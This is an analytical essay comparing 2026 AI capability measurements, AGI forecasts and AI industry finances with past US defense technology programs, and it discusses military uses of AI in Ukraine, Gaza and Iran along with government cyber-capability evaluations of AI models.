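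But several of the models behind this finding were unreleased, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this at the top and lists what was missing. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change.

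Here the measurement of AI most resembles SDI, where secrecy kept informed critics from answering Teller. METR had more freedom than Roy Woodruff, since it could publish its conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had cut the evidence, but readers still have to take the most important part on trust.

### Test scores and real work

METR's tasks are neater than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a computer can check the answers. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task might take much less time for somebody who already knows the project. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

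A follow-up, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), extended the method to other work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth across domains but very different horizons, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model that can handle programming tasks that take a person two days may therefore fail at other tasks that take a few minutes, whereas AGI would have to handle nearly all of them.

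In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

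To test something closer to an ordinary job, Epoch gave six leading models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of its index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). One small research office is a narrow sample, but the result shows that a model can get a record score without working as well as a competent employee.

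OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam thinks data from real tasks discredits the usual charts. He calculates that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Projections from test scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also says that the task length at which OpenAI's models reach 80 percent success has grown far more slowly since June than the projections have.

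OpenAI's four percentages suggest that the speed of progress depends on how much reliability is required. The two groups of tasks can be treated as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. If METR's curve runs through both points, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is not much slower than on METR's tests. But the 80 percent horizon barely rose, from about 13 minutes to 16.

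This calculation is crude because two points don't establish a curve, the 80 percent figures lie far outside the range that OpenAI reported, and its researchers may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. On METR's own tests, the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at very similar rates. Still, models may be learning to finish longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The ShellBench results are consistent with this, since even the best model succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. Dependability would matter more to an armed force than to a researcher who can run the agent again.

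### Four objections to AGI by 2027

In the Lawfare essay *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter compared predictions of AGI to the red scares. He was responding to *Situational Awareness*, a long manuscript in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Aschenbrenner reasoned that models had gone from a preschooler's level to a smart high school student's in four years, and that a similar increase in computing power would take them past graduate students.

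Kannegieter thought this argument needed four leaps of faith:

1. GPT-4 really was as capable as a bright high school student.
2. Language models could reason, instead of matching patterns in their training data.
3. Developers would not run out of good data.
4. Researchers would stop models from inventing facts.

His evidence for the second objection is out of date. He cited the best model's score of 43 percent on the original ARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning and on which people averaged 84 percent. Less than two years later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent in a test that the ARC Prize Foundation verified. He also reported that GPT-4 solved at most 10 percent of arithmetic problems once the numbers had five digits, but that result doesn't describe current models, which solve research-level mathematics. One can still argue that these systems match patterns in some deeper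 sense, but skeptics would need a new test that the systems fail to support that claim.

Other parts of the essay hold up better. Kannegieter objected to placing people and models on one scale of intelligence, since models do some things far better than a student and others far worse. The uneven results on real work support this objection. He noted that much expertise has never been written down, so developers cannot simply collect it as training data. He also argued that being "mostly reliable" is not enough for work in which each step builds on the last. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot correct its errors, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

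Kannegieter said that overcoming these obstacles would take new tools and more time, and that scale alone would not be enough. Developers did find new tools, including the training on checkable answers, and did so faster than a reader of his essay would expect. Whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2027 is still undecided.

### The same questions for each precedent

A measurement is most useful to outsiders when they can repeat it and need few further assumptions to judge from it whether the promise will be met. The programs differed in both respects.

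| Program | What people measured | Who measured it | Could outsiders repeat it? | How far the measure was from the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI's lasers | Power, energy and range | Laboratories and contractors | No, but independent physicists reviewed the data | Close |
| SDI's interceptors | Hits on test targets | The Army | No | Far, since the targets did not behave like an enemy's |
| Igloo White | Trucks destroyed | The Air Force | No | Close, but the counts were unreliable |
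| Strategic Computing | Driving speed, words recognized | DARPA and its contractors | Rarely | Far from machine intelligence |
| RMA | Computing power, bombing accuracy | Industry, the military, auditors | Yes for computers, partly for bombs | Far from certainty and quick victory |
| Third Offset Strategy | Spending, contracts, users | The Pentagon and auditors | Partly | Far, with no definition of success |
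| Replicator | Drones delivered | The Pentagon | No, the number is classified | Close to the promised delivery, far from any effect on China |
| Released AI models | Test scores, time horizons | Developers, METR, Epoch, ARC Prize Foundation | Mostly | Partway to AGI, far from military effect |
| Unreleased AI models | Test scores, researchers' productivity | Developers, sometimes METR | No | Partway to AGI, far from military effect |

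Released AI models do well on repeatability because several independent groups can test each new version within days or weeks. No program in the table had this kind of testing, and only the computing trends behind the RMA were as open to inspection.

AGI has no agreed requirement like the one SDI's critics used to show how weak its lasers were. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, but nobody knows what score would amount to AGI. It might be 190 or 300, or the index might keep rising without ever measuring some ability that AGI needs. At 14 points a year, 190 is about one year away and 300 is about nine, so the uncertainty about the target matters more than any uncertainty about the trend.

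Without a requirement for AGI, neither enthusiasts nor skeptics can show how far current systems are from meeting it, whereas SDI's critics could show that the gap was large. Parnas's objection to SDI's software also applies to AI, because good results on the tests that people can run don't guarantee good results in conditions they cannot reproduce. But AI developers can release a model, watch it fail and correct it, which Parnas said could never be done with missile-defense software.

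### A real trend and a wrong inference

The RMA's advocates could also point to a reliable trend in computing power. It was doubling about every two years in 1996, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted a far more transparent battlefield by 2010. At that rate, it would double seven times by then, a 128-fold gain. The trend continued as expected, but American forces were still looking for insurgents and roadside bombs that their sensors had missed.

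The advocates had measured only the first step of their argument, that computers were getting faster. They also assumed that faster computers would lead to sensors and networks that found nearly every enemy, and that finding the enemy would lead to quick victory. Computing power was not evidence for either of these later steps, so a better trend in it would not have strengthened their case. The number of links in Metcalfe's law was similarly not evidence of combat power.

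AI's trend is steeper than the growth in computing power during the RMA. The 50 percent time horizon doubled eight times in about three years, from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours, while computing power doubled seven times in the RMA's fourteen years. A skeptic can accept these measurements and still reject a conclusion drawn from them.

The strength of this objection depends on the claim. Someone who infers from time horizons that AGI will arrive assumes that progress on neat software tasks will continue and will extend to long, messy tasks in other fields. The results from Epoch's office and OpenAI's researchers show that the second assumption is not yet true. But time horizons and claims about AGI both concern how well a machine does intellectual work, so they are much more closely related than transistors and victory were.

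Predicting military effects requires further assumptions: that armed forces will obtain the models, reorganize around them and face enemies who fail to adapt. A time horizon measures none of these things. AI measurements therefore support claims about war little better than the computing trends of the 1990s did.

Skeptics can also underestimate a technology, as O'Hanlon did with drones. A real trend can produce important results that neither its promoters nor their critics predicted.

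### A test for the arrival claim

The measurements support a limited version of the claim that AGI is coming soon. AI models are improving very quickly at intellectual tasks with clear instructions and answers, and they have kept improving through several generations of tests. Someone who started with a low estimate of the chance of AGI soon because of past hype should raise it, since these results are much more likely if AGI is coming soon than if it is a century away. The results are less useful for deciding between 2028 and 2040, because progress on these tests would look much the same in either case until the obstacles that would delay AGI to 2040 appeared.

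A better test of AGI, defined as matching or exceeding people across nearly all cognitive tasks, would draw tasks at random from the real work of many occupations, including work that takes weeks and has no single right answer. Experienced people would do the same tasks with their usual background knowledge. Judges from each occupation would then grade the results without knowing which came from a machine. An independent group would have to keep the tasks secret, use the same harness for all models, and publish the passing score before anyone took the test.

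To say with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds at least 95 percent of the time in one occupation, such a test would need 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Covering 500 occupations would take 29,500 tasks, about 130 times the 228 that Fithian analyzed. Testers could repeat the test every year and count how many occupations a model passed. Unlike the Epoch index and the time horizon, that count would have a known end point, and a forecaster could reasonably extrapolate from it to estimate when a model would pass every occupation.

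If each task took a professional one week, the human side of the test would require about 1.2 million hours. At $100 an hour, it would cost roughly $118 million, less than half what the Pentagon spent on Millennium Challenge.

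## Whether commercial funding sets AI apart from defense programs

Nobody has yet run a test like that, but AI companies' customers run a cruder one whenever they decide whether to keep paying. SDI had no such customers. If having paying customers makes AI companies' claims more trustworthy, the failures of defense programs are weaker evidence against those claims.

### How a single buyer keeps a weak technology alive

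The Pentagon was the only customer for SDI, the rail gun and Future Combat Systems. It paid for the work, judged the results, and often used cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses a contractor's approved costs and adds a fee. Suppose a company expects to develop a weapon for $1 billion and negotiates a fee of $80 million. If the work costs $2 billion, the government pays $2.08 billion and the company still makes its $80 million. Under a fixed price of $1.08 billion, the company would lose $920 million, so it would have a strong reason to give up on a design that wasn't working.

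Governments use cost-plus contracts because a weapon that nobody has built before is very hard to price. Boeing agreed to a largely fixed price for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker in 2011 and has since lost more than $7 billion on it, even though tankers are far more familiar than lasers in orbit.

The people who run a program also need it to continue. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin points out that a program cancelled early can't prove its worth. A manager who believes in a program will therefore try to keep it going, and admitting its problems would help rival programs take its funding. Outsiders can rarely correct the manager's account, because much of the evidence is secret and the office that reports the results is often the one that asked for the money.

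The soldiers who will use a weapon usually have little say in buying it. Lin quotes a 2008 speech in which Robert Gates complained that much of the Pentagon was "preoccupied with future capabilities and procurement programs" while often neglecting the needs of troops in combat. The Army's nearly 10,000 unsuitable headsets are a more recent example, since the Army could keep producing them whether or not soldiers wanted them.

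The Pentagon can't easily switch contractors. According to the Quincy Institute, it had more than 50 major contractors in the 1980s and early 1990s, but after a wave of mergers it has essentially five. If one of them disappoints, only one or two others may be able to do the work.

A simplified example shows why the number of buyers matters. Suppose a technology doesn't work, but each buyer has a 30 percent chance of believing that it does. With one buyer, the developer has a 30 percent chance of keeping all its funding. With 1,000 buyers who judge independently, about 300 keep paying, so the developer loses about 70 percent of its sales. Having many buyers helps little if they copy one another, because together they then judge little better than one buyer would.

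But some single-customer programs succeed. Military buyers also paid for the atomic bomb, laser-guided bombs and GPS, which took 17 years to go from its first satellite to full operation. A buyer who is slow to cancel protects good technologies as well as bad ones. Having only one customer is therefore a reason to distrust a program's reports, but it isn't enough to show that the technology will fail.

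### The money behind frontier AI

Private companies pay for most frontier AI development. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending that four large technology firms plan for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. They spent more than $210 billion of this between July and September, 84 percent more than in the same months of 2025.

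| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital spending planned by four firms, 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| US private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Federal AI research and development, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion |

The figures for private investment and federal research come from Webster. The four firms plan to spend about 220 times as much as the federal government spent on AI research, but these are different kinds of spending. Capital spending buys buildings, chips and other equipment, much of which serves existing customers, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Federal research money can pay for work that no company would fund. A comparison with SDI is equally rough, but SDI's $30 billion would be about $75 billion today, which the four firms will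 spend in less than six weeks.

The best evidence on revenue comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, before the $16.3 billion of early 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that its sales for each dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in late 2025 to more than two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. This matters because fast growth would mean less if the company were selling its models below cost. It still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half year.

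User counts are weaker evidence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says a billion people use its Gemini model, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. But Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its other products, and many users pay nothing.

The Pentagon is a minor customer by comparison. Its 2025 contracts with four AI developers were worth at most $200 million each, about as much as Anthropic took in every two days in the first half of 2026.

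### Customers who can leave

The Pentagon ended its $200 million contract with Anthropic in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to a summary of Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*. Such a loss would have ended a program with a single customer, but Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) rose from roughly $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by early June, as Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports.

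The Pentagon did not cut Anthropic off from its other customers, so this was a milder test than it sounds. The company says its designation as a supply-chain risk applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so a dissatisfied customer can spend less by using its models less. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that by September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, and none accounted for more than 10 percent.

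Thousands of companies keep paying for AI models, and pay more each year, which is strong evidence that the models do useful work. SDI never faced this test, because no customer could buy Teller's X-ray laser, try it, and stop paying if it failed.

Selling shares adds another check, because investors can sue a company that misstates its results in a prospectus, and auditors must examine its annual accounts. SDI's managers risked much less when they described test results inaccurately, although Congress's auditors eventually caught some of the errors.

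### What revenue leaves out

A technology can be useful enough to sell well and still be far from AGI, so sales alone don't establish that AGI is near. In the 1980s companies paid for expert systems because the systems saved them money, as one did at Digital Equipment, but the method never led to a general-purpose reasoner. Someone in 1985 who took rising sales of expert systems as a sign of approaching machine intelligence would have been wrong. Today's models do a far wider range of work than any expert system did, so this precedent doesn't show that they will hit the same limit.

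Some customers are also barely committed. More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, each bring Anthropic at least $100,000 a year (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026)). Even the smallest company on that list has more than $7 billion in revenue, so $100,000 is less than 0.0015% of its revenue, and a manager could spend that on an experiment. The roughly 250 customers who pay at least $10 million a year are much better evidence of commitment.

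Run rates need particular care because companies choose when to announce them and no auditor checks them. In October 2026 a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a run rate of $50 billion and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)). OpenAI declined to comment, and outsiders can't check the figure because the company has not yet sold shares to the public, as Anthropic has.

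Anthropic's filing supports its claim of a $47 billion run rate. It shows second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, which would come to $46.4 billion over four such quarters. But even an accurate run rate assumes that sales will continue at their recent level, and it doesn't predict growth. Growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, though he believes it has probably picked up since.

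### Investors and the telecom boom

Investors pay for what they expect a company to earn, and their expectations can change much faster than the technology. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. By mid-November, after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares, some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion (The Paypers).

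CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest public share sale on record. The sale price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)), or about 32 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Its value briefly passed $2 trillion that day. Such swings in value do not measure changes in Claude's abilities, which did not fall by almost half in October and recover in November.

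Some buyers of Anthropic's shares were not judging the company. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that funds that automatically copy a stock index will buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. An analyst also suggested that some investors bought because they did not want to miss out.

The telecom boom of the late 1990s shows that private investors can overbuild. Network companies buried far more fiber-optic cable than they could use, partly because executives believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996 but was otherwise doubling about once a year. Over three years, the faster rate would multiply traffic by about 2,000 and the slower rate by eight.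 Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy.

The telecom companies had paying customers, competitors and private investors, but none of these prevented the mistake. Too many people relied on the same growth figure, so their decisions were not independent. Audits didn't always help either, since WorldCom's auditors missed billions of dollars in false accounting.

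The AI boom has some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic has signed seven contracts worth $630 billion for computing capacity and equipment, and Tully reports that it can't cancel $441 billion of that, or 70 percent. Anthropic must pay for this capacity for years even if its customers leave. The $441 billion equals nine and a half years of revenue at its second-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

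Some suppliers of this computing power or the chips for it, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also bought Anthropic shares in a separate $26 billion sale. Similarly, equipment makers such as Lucent lent telecom companies the money to buy their products. Such arrangements can make demand look stronger than it is, because some of the money customers spend came from the seller.

The large technology firms are also running short of spare cash. In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending at Amazon, Google and Meta exceeded their operating cash flow by about $45 billion, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over (Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*). Five big technology companies issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

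Much of the telecom companies' cable lay unused, while AI developers have struggled to get enough computing power, which makes overbuilding less likely in the near term. But a crash could waste more of the investment this time, because AI chips become outdated quickly, whereas the cable was still useful when demand caught up years later.

The internet transformed the economy even after the telecom companies failed, so a crash in AI shares would not show that AGI was impossible. A crash could still delay AGI by leaving developers with less money to train new models. Heavy spending is good evidence that investors expect rapid progress, but the telecom boom is a reason not to rely on their confidence to predict when AGI will arrive.

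### The commercial roots of network-centric warfare

Network-centric warfare also drew on commercial technology and methods. Its computers came from a competitive industry with millions of customers, and Wal-Mart had beaten its rivals with the methods that Cebrowski and Garstka admired. But commercial competition had tested those methods only in retail.

AI's commercial success is weak evidence of how well it would perform against a military opponent. When a law firm renews its subscription to an AI model, that is evidence that the model is useful for legal work, but almost none that it could plan an air campaign while an opponent feeds it false information. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, since companies that use AI to protect their networks face attackers who adapt to their defenses.

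### Start-ups that sell to the Pentagon

Defense technology start-ups promise to bring commercial discipline to weapons buying. In Lin's summary, they argue that cost-plus contracts reward complexity and delay, so they spend private capital first, deliver a basic version early and improve it within weeks as troops report problems. He adds that their confidence comes from their business model and design philosophy, and that they lack an established record of results.

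Investors have put large sums into young defense companies, though nobody knows how much. In 2024 the Quincy Institute collected three newspaper estimates of this venture capital: about $6 billion a year for military and aerospace firms, $33 billion for defense start-ups in 2022 alone, and a total of $125 billion over four years.

The brief's main example of failure is Rebellion Defense, which raised $150 million from investors, including Eric Schmidt, and was valued at $1 billion two years after its founding. Its chief executive, a former Pentagon official, staked the company's future on a contract for an AI tool that would warn troops of threats. In 2023 the Pentagon declined to fund the tool, and he resigned.

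Private investors took the losses, which is better than a cost-plus contract. But they kept Rebellion open for nearly four years, much as a program office might have, in the hope of a large contract that never came. The Quincy Institute also worries that the government would rescue a start-up that had won substantial defense contracts.

Ukraine was a more demanding customer because its forces urgently needed drones and could turn to other suppliers. American start-ups hoped to advertise their small drones as proven in battle, but most performed poorly. Users found them expensive, unreliable and hard to repair, and Ukrainian forces turned to Chinese drones that worked better, according to newspaper reports cited by the Quincy Institute. The start-ups' private funding had not exposed these problems before Ukrainian forces used the drones.

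In the United States, a start-up that sells mainly to the military still depends on one buyer, so it has the same reason as an older contractor to win over the people who decide what to buy. The new firms and their investors have hired dozens of former military officials. Palantir and SpaceX depend less on the military because they also have civilian customers, but those customers don't test targeting systems or missile-defense satellites.

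### What this difference means for the two claims

Commercial funding makes past defense programs much weaker evidence against the claim that AGI is near. The rail gun program could spend money for fifteen years without producing anything useful to anyone outside it, whereas AI models clearly do useful work for customers who can stop paying. Someone who doubts that AGI is near needs a different argument, such as that useful models may still lack something AGI requires, as expert systems did.

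Some of Lin's explanation for overselling still applies to the arrival claim, because AI companies depend on hopeful investors as well as satisfied customers. A developer valued at 32 times its yearly revenue has a strong incentive to say that much better models are coming soon, and customers can't check that forecast by testing the models it sells today.

Commercial funding does much less to weaken the precedents against the claim about AI's military effect. Armed forces are the only buyers for much of what AI might do in war, keep many of the results secret, and often judge their own programs. Even a tenfold increase in Anthropic's revenue would not be evidence of how well an AI-controlled drone swarm would work against an enemy that was jamming it.

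## Whether better AI becomes greater military power

AI could work well and still disappoint armies, as the RMA's sensors and networks did. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, predict a long delay because general-purpose technologies spread slowly through armies. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay argues that war destroys the conditions that make AI useful in business.

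### How electricity changed armies

A general-purpose technology must have many different uses. Screws don't qualify because, although every industry uses them, they always do the same job. Electricity qualifies, but factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor.

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology such as electricity affects armed forces in many small ways at once. By 1914 navies were using electricity for searchlights, radio and firing guns. Many people had expected a war-winning weapon, and in 1911 a magazine imagined electric waves that would burn everything across hundreds of miles by 1950. Bradley Fiske, an officer who led much of the US Navy's electrification, was a better forecaster than most, but even he wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness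 whatever".

Electricity also strengthened armies through industry. The share of power in American factories supplied by electric motors rose from less than 5 percent in 1899 to 55 percent in 1919, which made mass production easier. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Wartime spending explains part of that increase, but the factories could not have used the money as well without cheap electric power.

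Radio took decades to come into full military use. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried radios by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully. The main obstacle was resistance from its senior officers rather than the equipment. They had been masters of their ships at sea, and they saw that radio would let people on land give them orders.

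Ding and Dafoe add that armies gain most when their country has a strong civilian industry in the new technology. Russia's forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat, in 1904, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia's submarines were nearly as good as Britain's, which suggests that general backwardness was not the whole problem. The comparison is clever but thin, since it covers two countries and one technology.

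The modern wave of AI began in the early 2010s, so if AI follows electricity's timetable, its period of slow adoption could last until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that countries may now adopt technology faster, and that electricity had nothing like AI's autonomy. Halving the adoption time would move the date to the early 2030s, so the estimate gives reason to expect a delay but can't reliably predict its length.

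The telegraph is an awkward case in their history. They credit it with helping Prussia mobilize quickly and win in 1870, a year before the dynamo from which they date electricity's rise. One early use of a technology can therefore matter a great deal long before the full transformation.

### What war takes away from AI

Lindsay starts from the economics of prediction, in which good data and human judgment become more valuable as prediction gets easier. An AI weather forecast can give the chance of rain, for example, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. A ride-hailing company has both data and judgment, because it has standard maps and records of past trips, and everyone agrees on what a successful trip is.

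An army at war is short of both. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list eight conditions that favor automation, and Lindsay argues that war makes nearly all of them hard to meet. The table's right-hand column follows his argument. The middle column applies the same conditions to the kind of work done by PANDA, the Air Force's maintenance program.

| Condition | Predicting which aircraft part will fail | Commanding in war |
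|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Yes | Rarely |
| Many past examples | Yes | Few, because every war is different |
| Clear goals and feedback | Yes | Goals are disputed and change |
| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Mostly | No |
| No need for a detailed explanation | Mostly | No, since commanders must justify decisions |
| Tolerance for error | Some | Often, but not in nuclear operations |
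| Little change over time | Mostly | No, because the enemy adapts |
| No physical skill | Yes | No |

He therefore expects AI to do best in "the aspects of war that most resemble peace", such as logistics, personnel and medicine. He also points out that if AI sped up war, as some predict, the faster change would make past data less useful, and AI would then work less well.

Enemies would respond, and could corrupt the data an AI system uses or fight in places it was not trained for. Lindsay suggests that robots might even lengthen wars, because a country that risks only machines does not show how much it is willing to suffer. Its enemy may attack civilians or keep fighting to find out.

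Parts of this argument are out of date. The eight conditions suited programs trained for one task, whereas current language models have broad background knowledge and can reason through many steps. War can also produce a lot of data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of battlefield video from drone crews. The conditions about clear feedback and stable problems have held up better, since METR still finds that AI agents do worse on messy tasks.

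The larger weakness is that Lindsay dismisses AGI as science fiction. His theory explains why AI that needs human judgment would fall short of an army's expectations. But it assumes that no machine will exercise judgment as well as an experienced officer, so it can't show what would happen if one did.

### Ukraine and Gaza

Some of the most useful AI in Ukraine does a narrow job. An operator chooses a target, and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight even if jamming cuts the radio link. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven.

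Those figures appear to be estimates by people in the field, not results of a controlled trial. Watling and Reynolds's estimate implies that 20 to 40 percent of Ukraine's attack drones already succeed, so the software would improve results by a factor of about two and a half instead of five. That would still be a large gain for software.

Official claims can be much higher than outside estimates. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into the country in trucks. The service said that some drones used AI to finish their flights after losing their signal, and that the attack hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that it hit as many as 20 and destroyed about 10. Operators also steered the drones, so neither count measures what the AI contributed.

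In Gaza, Israel reportedly used software called Lavender to identify suspected militants, though its military denied using AI to identify terrorists. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives Lavender's rate of false identifications as 10 percent. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that the software had marked as many as 37,000 people, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes at that rate. Each mistake could put an innocent person on a list of targets, even though 90 percent accuracy would be a respectable score on many tests.

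### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which by then included Anthropic's Claude model. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

These counts do not show how much of the speed came from AI. Planners can choose the first day's targets long before a war. The average over the whole month was about 430 a day, less than half the first day's total. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a similar CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The article reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and it assumes that Maven played a central role.

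Published claims about Maven's speed differ widely. Republic World reports that targeting information once took 12 hours to deliver and now takes less than a minute. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that the whole process of finding and striking a target went from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, on the Bulgarian site Money.bg, reports a drop from weeks to hours. The accounts may cover different parts of the work, but outsiders can't check any of them while the Pentagon stays silent.

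A spokesman for US Central Command, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", as NDTV reports. The strike counts are consistent with faster decisions, but the military has released nothing that shows the decisions were smarter.

In the worst known mistake of the war, a missile struck a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 165 people, most of them girls between 7 and 12. Money.bg reports that, according to people familiar with a preliminary Pentagon inquiry, an American Tomahawk probably hit the school because of outdated coordinates. Public satellite images showed that the building had been separate from the neighboring military site since about 2017.

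The school strike in Iran supports Lindsay's point that AI depends on the data people give it, although nobody has established that AI selected the school. It also suggests that better AI could be used to compare every old entry in a target list with recent images. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI sped up the attacks but argues that analysts must know when to question the AI's recommendations.

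*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an independent study of Maven's early years, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the United States introduced AI into its targeting there, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The increase in harm counts against promises that AI would make strikes safer, but it does not prove that AI made targeting worse, because the United States also began carrying out many more strikes in Somalia in 2017.

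O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. The first day's strikes had targeted Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son had taken his place. Former officials said the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory, a mistake the advocates of network-centric warfare had also made.

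### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks fit the theory of slow change less well, because the software is the weapon and doesn't need a vehicle built around it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete.

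In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also took over a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

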